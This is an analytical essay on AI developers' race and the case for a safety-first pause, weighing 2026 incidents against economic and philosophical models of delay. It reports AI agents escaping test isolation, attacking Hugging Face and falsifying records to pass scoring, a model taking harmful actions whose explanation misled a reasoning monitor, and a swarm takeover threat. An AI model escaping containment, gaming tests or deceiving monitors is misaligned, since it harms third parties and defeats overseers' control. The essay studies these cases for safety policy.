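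Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed how serious these faults were. Once Anthropic knew what to look for, it built a simulation in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. That is a large improvement, but it is hard to tell how far it carries over to real systems, because the newer models did harm only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation.

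Monitoring would also have been only a partial solution. Anthropic's new live monitors, which block dangerous actions, reliably catch this behaviour. But the monitors that review a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's explanation led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

### Haste or ordinary error

Only some of these failures show clear signs of haste. The times below are rough estimates of how long it would have taken to find the fault or add a safeguard.

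| Case | Sign of haste | What might have prevented the harm | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing | Launch a day after Google's announcement | Long test conversations | Days |
| GPT-4o's launch | One week of safety tests, according to the press | Tests with vulnerable users in mind | Probably months |
| GPT-4o's April update | Release despite testers' doubts | A test for flattery | Days |
| OpenAI's agents | Tests restarted two days after a breach | Monitoring used elsewhere in the company | Up to five weeks |
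| Anthropic's models | None reported | Checking the internet connection | About a day |

Most of these times are short. A six-month pause would have been far longer than needed for most of the specific faults, but no pause would have achieved much unless someone ran the right check. The exceptions are GPT-4o's effect on vulnerable people, which may take months to appear, and the habits the 2026 models learned in training.

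An organisation outside the race had a similar accident. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of its tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the institute had deliberately given the model internet access. The institute has no product to launch, so competitive pressure probably didn't cause this choice. But the model came from a company in the race, and hurried training might have made it more reckless. Anthropic searched its training data for the cause of the biased reasoning but found no definite one.

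Longer testing before release would not necessarily have prevented the 2026 incidents, because they happened during testing. Running more tests in the same faulty environment would have given Anthropic's models more chances to attack somebody. A safety-first phase that only delays products would not remove this danger. Developers would also have to secure their test environments, and perhaps stop training more capable models until they had done so.

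Competition may still have contributed indirectly. After the attack, OpenAI paused a major stage of training on the models it planned to release, moved staff to security work and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It reports significant costs and delays to its research. OpenAI could have accepted some of that delay in June, when the first alert came, and a company not worried about its rivals might have been more willing to do so. The published evidence does not establish that competition was why OpenAI didn't slow down then.

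### The case for releasing early

Defenders of early release can point out that nobody can anticipate everything people will do with a product. Microsoft, for example, did not expect so many people to treat a search engine as a companion. If a model makes a serious mistake once in every million conversations, testers who hold 10,000 conversations have only a 1% chance of seeing it. They would need about three million conversations for a 95% chance, and a popular chatbot has that many in a few hours.

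Real use can also reveal behaviour that a model does not show when it recognises a test. Anthropic says that building tests that show how a model typically behaves in use is an open research problem. Its new tests were better because Anthropic had learned from a real failure what to measure. A developer that kept every system in the laboratory until it was certain the system was safe might wait for years and still be testing for the wrong faults.

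Other companies can also learn from one company's failure. OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search for attacks by its own models, and within a day Anthropic found three that it had overlooked for months.

Society also needs time to adapt. Altman argued in OpenAI's 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and Beyond* that a gradual transition would let people experience the benefits and drawbacks of AI and give institutions time to respond. Parents can learn to supervise their children's use of chatbots, companies can strengthen their defences, and judges can work out who is liable for what. If developers instead worked in private for five years and then released a far more capable system, everyone would have to make these adjustments at once, and mistakes would do more harm than they do with today's weaker systems. On this view, early release is cautious because it spreads the risk over many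 small steps.

This is a strong argument for ordinary software and for most of what chatbots do. For example, users noticed the problem with the flattering update immediately, OpenAI withdrew the update within days, and developers began to take flattery more seriously.

### Where learning from release fails

The argument depends on someone noticing the harm soon. People posted screenshots of GPT-4o's flattery because it was funny, but a person developing a delusion may tell only the chatbot. In a product with 500 million users, a fault that seriously harms one in ten million users each week would harm about 30 people if the company found it in four days, and 2,600 if that took a year. The 2026 attacks were also easy to miss, and Anthropic took about seven months to find the January one.

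A limited release is a compromise between waiting and releasing to everyone. If 1% of 500 million users each had one conversation a day with a new model, they would produce five million conversations on the first day, enough to expose a mistake that occurs once in a million conversations. But users have to recognise the mistake. In OpenAI's small trial of the update that made its model flatter users, people seemed to like the new model, which is one reason the company released it.

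Small failures do not reliably prevent larger ones, even when people notice them, because companies must also act on what they learn. Bing's chatbot had already behaved worse in some long conversations in 2023. In August 2025, on the day the Raine family sued, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards could still become less reliable as a conversation went on. OpenAI staff saw the first signs of the agents' misbehaviour six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but the company did not learn enough from them in time.

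Some harms cannot be undone. Hugging Face could replace its stolen passwords, but a company cannot bring back a user who has died or recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. When such a harm is also very large, a single failure can outweigh all the lessons learned from failures.

Those harmed while developers learn from their mistakes often did not choose to take the risk. Hugging Face, for example, had no say in OpenAI's experiment. Users do agree to terms of service, but probably few of them think of themselves as test subjects.

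### What the cases imply about catastrophe

None of these systems came close to causing a global catastrophe. Anthropic found that its models kept to their assigned exercises, did not work together and did not try to hide what they had done. OpenAI's agents were trying to pass a test, often got in one another's way and sometimes refused to take part. METR judged that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe through automated research. That judgement covers models from the same period as the incidents, but it does not cover other kinds of risk.

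The attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI calls a "warning shot", is more worrying as an example of how people might lose control of AI. Hundreds of agents escaped isolation and cooperated for days on something no human had asked for. METR found that in about 7% of the records it examined, agents had falsified some of what they appeared to have done. The falsifications were small, and OpenAI found little evidence that the agents were trying to deceive people as well as the scoring program. But OpenAI did not realise what was happening until after Hugging Face had announced the attack.

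How much such an incident should raise an estimate of the chance of catastrophe depends on how much more likely it was in a world heading for catastrophe than in one where AI development ends well. Someone who put the chance at 10% should raise it to 25% if the incident was three times as likely, but only to about 12% if it was 1.2 times as likely. Such an incident can also reduce the danger by making developers more careful, as happened when OpenAI extended its monitoring.

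The cases are better evidence about containment than about the goals AI systems might ultimately have. Before July, a developer might reasonably have hoped that an isolated test environment would hold a model long enough for people to study it. That hope now looks much less reasonable for models with strong hacking skills. OpenAI did regain control once it understood the problem. It stopped the tests soon after it began investigating the 19 July alert and had shut down almost all copies of the research model by 23 July, but on 29 July it found one more still running.

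## When waiting pays

Checking whether a test environment is connected to the internet takes about a day, so Anthropic clearly should have done it. Delaying AGI for years is a harder decision. It might prevent a catastrophe, or it might postpone cures and prosperity needlessly because the system would have been safe anyway. Economists and philosophers have tried to work out when such a delay is worthwhile, but most of their models assume a single decision-maker for the whole world, so they leave out rivals who do not wait.

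### Regret and option value

Regret is the extra loss from a choice compared with the best choice in hindsight. In this example, a developer can go ahead with AGI now or wait a few years, and doesn't know whether alignment is easy or hard. The losses below are in arbitrary units, with a catastrophe set at 100.

| Choice | Loss if alignment is easy | Loss if alignment is hard | Greatest regret |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
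| Go now | 0 | 100 | 80 |
| Wait | 5 | 20 | 5 |

If alignment is hard, a developer that goes ahead loses 100 when it could have lost 20, so its regret is 80. If alignment is easy, a developer that waits loses 5 unnecessarily, so its regret is 5. A developer that wants to minimize its maximum regret should therefore wait. This rule doesn't require probabilities, which is useful when estimates of the danger range from almost zero to almost 100%. But it also means the developer should wait however unlikely the hard case is.

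If p is the chance that alignment is hard, the expected loss is 100p from going ahead and 5 + 15p from waiting. Waiting has the lower expected loss when p is above 5/85, or about 6%.

The loss of 20 in the hard case consists of 5 for the delay and 15 for the danger that remains afterwards. If c is the cost of delay and R is the remaining danger, waiting has the lower expected loss when

$$p>\frac{c}{100-R}.$$

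The answer changes if waiting teaches the developer little, or if the delay itself is expensive.

| Case | Cost of delay | Remaining danger if alignment is hard | Greatest regret from going | Greatest regret from waiting | Wait if the chance of "hard" is above |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original example | 5 | 15 | 80 | 5 | 6% |
| Waiting teaches little | 5 | 93 | 2 | 5 | 71% |
| Delay costs more | 50 | 15 | 35 | 50 | 59% |

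Two people who both put the chance of "hard" at 30% could therefore disagree about waiting if one expects a few years of research to solve most of the problem and the other expects it to solve almost nothing. Much of the disagreement over a safety-first phase is about how much that research would achieve, although the participants usually argue about the probability of doom.

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, studied irreversible decisions, such as building on a wilderness. They found that if people expect to learn more later, keeping the choice open has a value of its own, which a comparison of average costs and benefits misses. Suppose the chance of "hard" in the original example is 10%. A developer that launched now would have an expected loss of 10. Waiting and then launching the same system would raise that to 15, while using the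 time to find and fix problems would lower it to 6.5. Acting on what it learns therefore reduces the developer's expected loss by 8.5, which is more than the 5 added by the delay.

A developer gets this benefit only if it is willing to change its plans. If a company plans the launch party before it finishes safety tests, as OpenAI reportedly did with GPT-4o, the tests have little option value.

Option value, the benefit of keeping choices open, favours waiting only when going ahead would close off more than waiting would. Waiting can also have irreversible effects. People who die during a delay will not benefit from a cure that arrives afterwards, and a temporary ban might become permanent.

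### Learning before use or through use

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies similar reasoning to an economy that can adopt a new technology one sector at a time. The technology is more productive than the old one but may cause a disaster, and nobody knows at first whether the danger is real. After a disaster, some sectors may be unable to go back to the old technology. The best policy is to adopt the new technology gradually, typically starting slowly in the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage and speeding up as people learn more.

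The *Online Appendix* by Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) gives the greatest damage at which a sector should still adopt. With slightly simplified notation, it is

$$L=\alpha+(\rho-g_N)\left[\frac{\alpha-x}{\mu\lambda\eta}-\frac{x}{\rho-g_O}\right].$$

Here α is the new technology's output and x is the old technology's, both relative to the new one's productivity. The chance that the danger is real is μ, the yearly rate of disaster if it is real is λ, and the chance that a sector cannot switch back is η. The discount rate is ρ, and the new and old technologies improve at rates g_N and g_O.

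Suppose the new technology produces twice as much as the old one and grows at 3% rather than 2%, with a discount rate of 5%. Suppose also that there is a 20% chance that the danger is real, a 5% yearly rate of disaster if it is, and a 50% chance of being unable to switch back. A sector should then adopt the new technology if a disaster would cost it less than about 2.7 times its output each year. If people learn enough to halve the probability that the danger is real, this threshold rises to 4.7 and more sectors should adopt it.

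Faster progress can be a reason to adopt more slowly. In the same example, raising the new technology's growth from 3% to 4% lowers the threshold to 1.8. The damage grows with the technology's productivity, so a sector that cannot switch back is stuck with damage that grows faster. If every sector could always switch back, there would be no limit on the damage worth risking. Firms that bear only part of the damage won't follow the best schedule on their own, so a regulator would have to slow them down.

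*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) generally favours faster adoption if people can discover the harms only by using the technology, because problems then come to light sooner. The case for faster adoption is stronger when people can undo it. Gans also notes that legal uncertainty can discourage innovation, citing a finding that patents on medical implants fell by 35% after the prospect of extended product liability arose.

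Gans's argument applies well to a chatbot that flatters its users, since users will notice the flattery and the company can withdraw the chatbot. It applies poorly to AGI if a serious mistake means losing control of the system. Between those extremes, a developer could let people learn from limited use in places where failure would do little harm, which is roughly what Acemoglu and Lensman recommend.

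### Growth against extinction

How much risk would be worth taking to become much richer? In *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), which a journal published the following year, the economist Charles Jones imagines an AI that raises consumption by g each year it runs but has a chance δ each year of killing everyone. People should run it until their consumption reaches the level c* at which

$$v(c^*)=\frac{g}{\delta}.$$

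The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. For the average American it is about 6, because a year of life is worth roughly $250,000 and a year's consumption is about $40,000. This ratio rises as people get richer, since they have more to lose and need extra money less. People should stop the AI once a year of life is too valuable to risk for further growth.

With growth of 10% a year and an extinction risk of 1% a year, the right side is 10. How long it takes to get from 6 to 10 depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value, which economists measure with the parameter γ.

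| How quickly extra consumption loses value | How long to run the AI | Consumption at the end | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Slowly (γ = 1) | 40 years | 55 times as high | 33% |
| Faster (γ = 2) | 4.5 years | 57% higher | 4% |
| Faster still (γ = 3) | 2.4 years | 27% higher | 2% |

If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, the right side falls to 5, which is already below 6, so people should not run the AI at all. Jones made up both risk figures to show how sensitive the answer is to the risk.

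A second version of the model has a single risk of extinction at the start. With γ = 2, people should accept a risk of up to 4.9% for growth of 10% a year, and only 7.1% for infinite consumption, because there is a limit to how much money can improve a life. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to 29%, because a longer life does not lose its value the way extra money does. Medicine is therefore the strongest reason to hurry, and someone who expects AI mainly to make people richer should be quite cautious.

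Caring more about future generations lowers the acceptable risk nearly to zero if AI only makes people richer. If it also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk can rise above 90%, because all those future people would live longer too. This odd result assumes that the only choice is between using AI now and never using it. If humanity could have the same medicine 20 years later at much lower risk, most of those future people would still benefit. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay while safety research reduces the danger, but the model does not include such research. Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* (2024) does consider pauses, and after a correction to its code in August 2025, a pause is worthwhile under some settings.

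### Bostrom's case for speed

The philosopher Nick Bostrom is best known for warning about superintelligence, but he argues for building it fairly soon in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. He says critics are wrong to compare AGI to Russian roulette, because someone who plays it is healthy and would live if he put the gun down. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will eventually die unless medicine improves enormously.

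His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left, which is roughly global life expectancy minus the median age. With it, Bostrom assumes that everyone could keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, and so live for another 1,400 years on average. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, it raises life expectancy as long as

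$$(1-x)\times1400>40,$$

or x is below about 97%. The high figure comes almost entirely from the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the same calculation would give a limit of 33%.

Few people propose never building superintelligence, so the more useful question is how long to wait. In Bostrom's timing model, safety work reduces the launch risk by a fixed percentage each year, while people go on dying at the usual rate. The best delay is

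$$t^*=\frac{1}{r}\ln\left[\frac{p_0(m_0+r)}{m_0-m_1}\right],$$

where p₀ is the risk of launching today, r is the continuous rate at which it falls, and m₀ and m₁ are the death rates before and after a successful launch. If the result is negative, the best delay is zero. With Bostrom's death rates, the formula gives these delays:

| Yearly fall in launch risk | Launch once risk is below | Delay if risk starts at 5% | Delay if it starts at 20% | Delay if it starts at 50% |
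|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None |
| 10% | 19% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

A year's delay means losing about 2.5% of the population, so it is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk by more than 2.5 percentage points. Very slow safety work never achieves this, while very fast work needs only a short delay. The longest delays are justified when safety work moves at a moderate pace, especially if the starting risk is high. If research cut the risk by two-thirds a year, close to the effect on hazard that Gan assumes, a developer facing a 20% risk should wait about two years.

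Bostrom then adds more realistic preferences. If people care less about the distant future, a launch that might kill them soon looks worse. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the eight-month delay in the table becomes 2.6 years. But if life after AGI is also twice as good as life today, the best delay drops back to zero. Most people would refuse a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately, and accounting for this makes the best delays longer.

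#### Hurry first, then pause

Bostrom's most detailed models separate the time before anyone can build AGI from the time between building it and deploying it widely. He expects a "safety windfall" as soon as AGI exists, because researchers can then examine the real system and use it to help with their work. He expects their progress to be very rapid for weeks or months, stay fast for about a year, slow over several more years, and eventually become very slow.

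If most safety progress comes soon after AGI exists, that is the best time to pause. In many of Bostrom's scenarios the best pause lasts from a few months to a few years, and in some it is better to reach AGI sooner so that this productive period starts earlier. He summarises the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

If researchers can test the system as they go, adjusting the length of a pause to the results is better than fixing it in advance. In one version of the model, nobody knows at first whether the risk is 1%, 99% or something in between. The system takes a new test each time safety work cuts its risk by another fifth, and its chance of failing equals its risk at the time. The best policy is to launch early if it keeps passing and continue safety work if it keeps failing. This is another example of option value, which Bostrom stresses exists only if the people in charge let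 the results affect their decision.

He also lists ways a pause could go wrong. A pause that comes too early could discredit later ones. Military projects might get an exemption, or better chips and algorithms might accumulate and then cause a sudden jump in capability. He is most comfortable with a pause in which a leader uses its own lead to take precautions, because it ends automatically when a competitor catches up.

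### The objections to Bostrom

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom counts only people alive today. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström finds this especially troubling because Bostrom's earlier work helped persuade many people to care about the distant future. He calls the limitation a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom disown reckless conclusions others draw from the paper. In the online discussion of Bostrom's paper, Bostrom replied that he does not endorse this stance as the whole of morality. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view, and that philosophers can usefully examine one part at a time.

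Weighing the risk from superintelligence against ordinary deaths, as Bostrom's model does, is reasonable in philosophy, but the choice greatly affects how long the best delay is. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) instead weighs that risk against other threats to humanity's survival. In this model, humanity should keep waiting as long as a year of safety work improves its chances by more than those other threats reduce them. Suppose other threats have a 0.1% chance of ending civilisation each year, and the AI risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth of its current level each year. The best delay is then about 29 years, by which time the AI risk is below 1%. With the same AI risk, Bostrom's model gives eight months.

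Even a little concern for future people can justify a much longer wait. A commenter on Bostrom's paper recalculated that eight-month delay for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy to benefit later generations. They would wait 11 years, which would cut the risk at launch from about 19% to 6%, and could still expect to live for 1,008 years.

Jan Kulveit objected in the same discussion that the calculation leaves out things people alive today want, including happy lives for their children and for the world not to end. Bostrom accepted that concern for children favours waiting, but pointed out that concern for elderly parents favours hurrying. That answers only part of the objection, because someone with no living relatives might still want humanity to survive.

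#### Consent

A heart patient decides whether to have the operation, but Häggström argues that nobody has asked the world's population whether to risk everyone's death for a thousand-year life, and that most people would find the idea absurd. He admits that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, but thinks a solid majority of humanity should agree first. When Kulveit made a similar complaint, Bostrom replied that one can work out the consequences of a choice without deciding who ought to make it. He expects the real decision to come from processes that are far from ideal, so people need to know which choice to push for.

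The reply defends the calculation, but it does not justify a launch. Doctors may not operate on an unwilling patient just because the operation would raise his life expectancy, and a failed launch would also kill people who had refused it.

#### The assumptions behind the 97%

In a footnote, Bostrom lets the probability of doom stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. One critic noticed that, in the simple model, a 97% chance of killing everyone is therefore equivalent to a plan to kill 97% of people for certain and let the rest live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would reject that plan. Bostrom answered that the model shows only when life expectancy rises, and that calling a 97% risk "acceptable" would be highly misleading. He added that killing people in a lottery may be morally different from allowing technology to progress. Jones also treats the two risks as equivalent, but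 notes that many people would be more cautious about extinction.

Bostrom also said that he chose the 1,400-year figure somewhat arbitrarily, to show that life expectancy can rise despite a high risk. Life expectancy is an average, so it doesn't show how the extra years would be distributed. If only 1% of people received the treatments and everyone else lived as before, the limit would still be about 25%, even though 99% of people would be risking their lives without gaining any years.

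Other critics asked why superintelligence should be the only way to live longer. Bostrom replied that progress in longevity medicine has been slow so far, though AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. He also considers a case in which people become confident that medicine, without superintelligence, will cut the rate of age-related decline by 90% within five years. He thinks it might then make sense to wait 50 years for AGI, since fewer people would die in that time than in ten years at today's death rates. He does not estimate how likely such a breakthrough is.

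The paper shows that delaying AGI would lead to deaths, and that preventing them can justify accepting some risk. Its case for launching at a risk of 20% or 50% is much weaker, because it depends on assuming that people would live very long lives, that future people don't matter, and that the decision-maker has the right to risk everyone else's lives.

### When safety research works best

A pause accomplishes little if researchers cannot yet study the problem. Amodei objected to the 2023 pause letter for this reason, since the models of the time could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of much deception, cheating or hacking. By September 2026, newer models could do all of these, and he called them an "almost endless gold mine of insight".

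He also thought time was running out. AI had begun to speed up its own development that summer, and the attack on Hugging Face convinced him that similar behaviour in a more capable system could be disastrous. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of such agents might be able to take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers, causing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thought slowing down made sense in 2026 because researchers had less time left and more to study.

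Some safety research has proved useful for systems built years later. In 2017 researchers used human feedback to train AI on Atari games and simulated robots, and OpenAI later used the method to make chatbots follow instructions. Researchers published tests for flattery two years before OpenAI released an update that flattered users. Preparing secure test environments and training auditors also take time, and both can begin before AGI exists.

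Starting early has not solved other problems. OpenAI has studied reward hacking for a decade and still cannot prevent all of it. More years with weak models might have helped only slightly, because a model has to be capable enough to find some ways of cheating before researchers can observe them.

If a developer can pause for only one year, the timing matters a great deal. Say early research cuts the risk by 10% a year and late research by 50%. A year's pause then reduces a 20% risk to 18% if it comes early and to 10% if it comes late. This favours saving the pause for later, as Bostrom advises, but waiting until AGI exists has two problems.

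The developer has to notice when to stop, and when AI improves itself through many small steps, a company might pass the right moment without realising it. An AI system can also do harm before anyone deploys it, as OpenAI's agents did during a test. In Bostrom's models the catastrophe can happen only at launch, so studying a finished AGI in the laboratory is safe. Suppose instead that a year of research on the finished system cuts the launch risk from 20% to 10%, but there is a 5% chance of a catastrophic escape during that year. The total risk is then 14.5%, so the pause is still worthwhile. If the chance of escape were above about 11%, launching immediately would be safer than pausing, and not building the system yet would be safer still.

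Amodei's version avoids some of this danger because he wants to slow down before models reach critical levels of capability. He thinks today's models are already close enough to the dangerous ones for researchers to learn what they need from studying them. If he is right, developers can get much of Bostrom's windfall without first building the system they worry about.

### Whether safety measures can make things worse

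Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, question whether safety work helps at all. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk, which will help her climb higher but won't stop her from falling eventually. Giving her the chalk turns a broken bone into a fatal accident. Safety measures might similarly prevent small AI failures until the systems are powerful enough for a failure to be catastrophic.

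The argument has four premises:

1. AI will eventually have a serious safety failure, such as one that directly kills at least 10,000 people.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the outcome is likely to be.
3. Safety measures are likely to make AI more powerful by the time it first fails.
4. People should not do something if they expect it to make things worse.

Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle in which plausible steps lead to an implausible conclusion. They do not think it applies to things like sterilising surgical instruments, because clean instruments do not become more dangerous over time.

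The weakest premise is the first. Suppose an early failure would cause 10 units of harm and a late one 100. If failure is certain, safety measures that delay it raise the harm from 10 to 100. But if they reduce the chance of any failure to below 10%, they lower the expected harm. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety measures can work that well, because they depend on fallible people and devices, and because control gets harder to improve as it nears perfection, whereas causing damage takes no precision. They also doubt that AI can solve the problem by improving safety as fast as it increases the danger, because even a brief lag could be disastrous.

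A small yearly risk adds up if it never falls. At 1% a year, the chance of at least one failure in a century is 63%. But if the yearly risk starts at 1% and halves every year, the total never exceeds 2%. The first premise therefore requires that risk cannot keep falling quickly. Nobody has shown this, and it doesn't follow from the fact that no safety measure is perfect.

Cappelen and colleagues concede in a footnote that the second premise also has a limit. Once the climber is high enough for any fall to kill her, more chalk cannot make the fall worse. Similarly, if AI could already kill everyone, delaying the failure would not make it worse unless a more powerful system could do something worse than kill people. The delay would also give people more years of life and more time to prevent the failure.

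An early AI failure helps only if it stops development or teaches developers something. The early misbehaviour of Bing's chatbot and of OpenAI's agents did too little of either to prevent later trouble. Those failures were far smaller than the disasters Cappelen and colleagues have in mind, and one that killed 10,000 people might well stop development. But anyone who withheld safety measures in that hope would be accepting those deaths without knowing whether development would stop.

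A safety-first phase also differs from chalk in that it halts the climber instead of helping her go higher. If failure were certain and grew worse with power, the sensible response would be to stop making AI more powerful, as the strictest critics of the race want.

The argument has some force against fixes that hide a fault without removing its cause. If a developer trains a model against the tests that revealed its cheating, the model may learn to cheat in ways those tests miss. The developer could then feel safe enough to build a stronger model with the same fault. Time spent on such fixes would make waiting look more productive than it was.

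## The argument that delay hands the lead to less careful developers

A developer that stops to work on safety can't make its rivals stop too. If a less careful rival overtakes it, the delay may make a catastrophe more likely. This is probably the most common objection to a safety-first phase, and many people who take the dangers of AGI seriously agree with it.

The argument has four premises:

1. If we don't build AGI, somebody else will.
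2. They are close enough to overtake us if we slow down.
3. They are less careful than we are, or would use AGI for worse purposes.
4. If we stay ahead, we can spend part of our lead on safety.

The argument assumes that a rival is close behind, since otherwise a developer could safely wait. It also assumes that the rival is less careful or has worse intentions, since otherwise it would matter much less who won. Finally, it assumes that the leader would use its lead to slow down at some point, since otherwise staying ahead would do little to make AGI safer.

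"We" may mean a company or a country, and the remedy depends on which. One American law could slow every American company, but it would not slow China.

### Who makes the argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 plan is about a lead held by a country. He thought the United States could "cash in" part of its lead to work on alignment while AI was rapidly improving itself. As Rendall and colleagues recount, he expected Washington to then set up an international safety regime from a position of strength.

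Amodei described a similar plan in 2024, which he called the "entente" strategy. A coalition of democracies would build powerful AI quickly and keep advanced chips from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority and share the benefits with countries that supported it. Two years later he wants to slow down, but he has kept part of the argument. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he writes that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that a pause is infeasible and undesirable. He denies that his "race to the top" means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, though he admits that a company in the lead also speeds up the field.

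American officials tend to leave out the idea of using the lead to work on safety. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls it "imperative" that the United States and its allies win the race. Companies have also used the race to argue against regulation. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reports that OpenAI told the government that limits on training AI with copyrighted material would hurt the country's chances against China.

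Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that the national version also assumes AGI would give whoever controls it a "decisive strategic advantage", or enough superiority to dominate the world. If it did not, a country that came second could catch up later, and losing would be much less frightening.

### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Some companies have written the argument into their safety policies. Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026. One executive said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

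Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, separates what the company plans to do whatever other developers do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For AI that dramatically speeds up AI research, for example, Anthropic thinks every leading developer should make a strong argument that its models have no dangerous goals, or are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own. Anthropic itself plans to keep and analyse records of its important development work, test its models' alignment and publish the results. It promises to meet the stricter industry standard only when it is confident that the other relevant developers are doing so.

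Anthropic gave up its promise to pause on the grounds that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes in its policy that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it based the decision on a prediction.

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, allows the company to relax its safeguard requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective".

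The clause makes some sense for misuse. If criminals can already get dangerous help from a rival's model, withholding the same help may protect few people. It makes less sense for loss of control, because a second uncontrolled system is dangerous even if one already exists. The company that wants to relax its safeguards also judges whether doing so would be harmful.

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* shows that the company was still applying the existing version on 1 September, when it classified its Astra model as having reached the critical level for hacking ability.

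### The arithmetic of slowing down

Let q be the chance that a developer reaches AGI before its rival, R the risk of catastrophe if it does, and T the risk if the rival gets there first. The total risk is

$$qR+(1-q)T.$$

Suppose the developer has a 90% chance of reaching AGI first, with a 30% risk from its own system and a 50% risk from its rival's. Slowing down halves the risk from its own system but makes the developer less likely to get there first.

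| Choice | Chance of arriving first | Risk from own system | Risk from rival's system | Total risk |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Race | 90% | 30% | 50% | 32% |
| Slow down and keep most of the lead | 70% | 15% | 50% | 25.5% |
| Slow down and lose the lead | 30% | 15% | 50% | 39.5% |

Slowing down reduces the total risk as long as the developer keeps at least a 51% chance of arriving first. The argument for racing is therefore correct only in some circumstances, even if the rival is more dangerous.

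The same formula can be written as

$$T-q(T-R).$$

The developer's presence in the race lowers the total risk by its chance of winning multiplied by its safety advantage over the rival. If racing makes the developer nearly as dangerous as its rival, it has little safety advantage to lose. For instance, if its own system carried a 45% risk while racing, the total risk would be 45.5%. Halving the risk from its own system would lower the total to about 42%, even if its chance of winning fell to 30%.

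#### If the rival wins safely

The formula treats a rival's safe victory as no loss at all. Someone who fears that China would use AGI to establish a lasting dictatorship would disagree. If v is the developer's enmity, on the same scale from 0 to 1 as in Armstrong and colleagues' model, the expected loss becomes

$$qR+(1-q)\left[T+(1-T)v\right].$$

This makes it more important to stay ahead.

| How bad a rival's safe victory would be | Slow down if the chance of arriving first stays above |
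|---|---:|
| No loss | 51% |
| Half as bad as a catastrophe | 68% |
| As bad as a catastrophe | 74% |

If slowing down leaves the developer with a 70% chance of winning, it is worthwhile unless a rival's safe victory would be more than 65% as bad as a catastrophe.

People who agree about alignment can therefore still disagree about racing. A commenter on *The Hopium Wars*, a 2024 essay by the physicist Max Tegmark, guessed that Amodei put the chance of AI catastrophe at 5–25% but the chance of permanent authoritarianism, if nobody intervened, at 50–75%. The guess fits the example well. If a permanent dictatorship was as bad as a catastrophe, slowing down in the example would be very slightly better than racing if a rival's safe victory had a 60% chance of leading to one, but racing would be better if that chance was 75%.

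#### If winning does not end the race

The formula also assumes that only the winner's system can cause a catastrophe. Suppose the other side builds AGI soon afterwards, and the two systems carry independent risks of 30% for the careful developer's and 50% for its rival's. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then 65%, regardless of who was first. If the careful developer halves the risk from its own system, the chance falls to 57.5%.

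The winner can escape this conclusion only by stopping the rival from building AGI or by using its own AGI to protect everyone from the rival's. Amodei expects well-built AI to be among the best defences against carelessly built AI. If he is right, building AGI first has some value even without world domination, but the leader would need enough time to set up those defences before the rival's system arrived.

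### How far behind the rivals are

Chinese models are fairly close to American ones. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* puts them several months or more behind. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best closed models on the market in early December. Kimi is the strongest open-weight model, and anyone can download it, including developers that do no safety work. Epoch AI estimated in October that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity.

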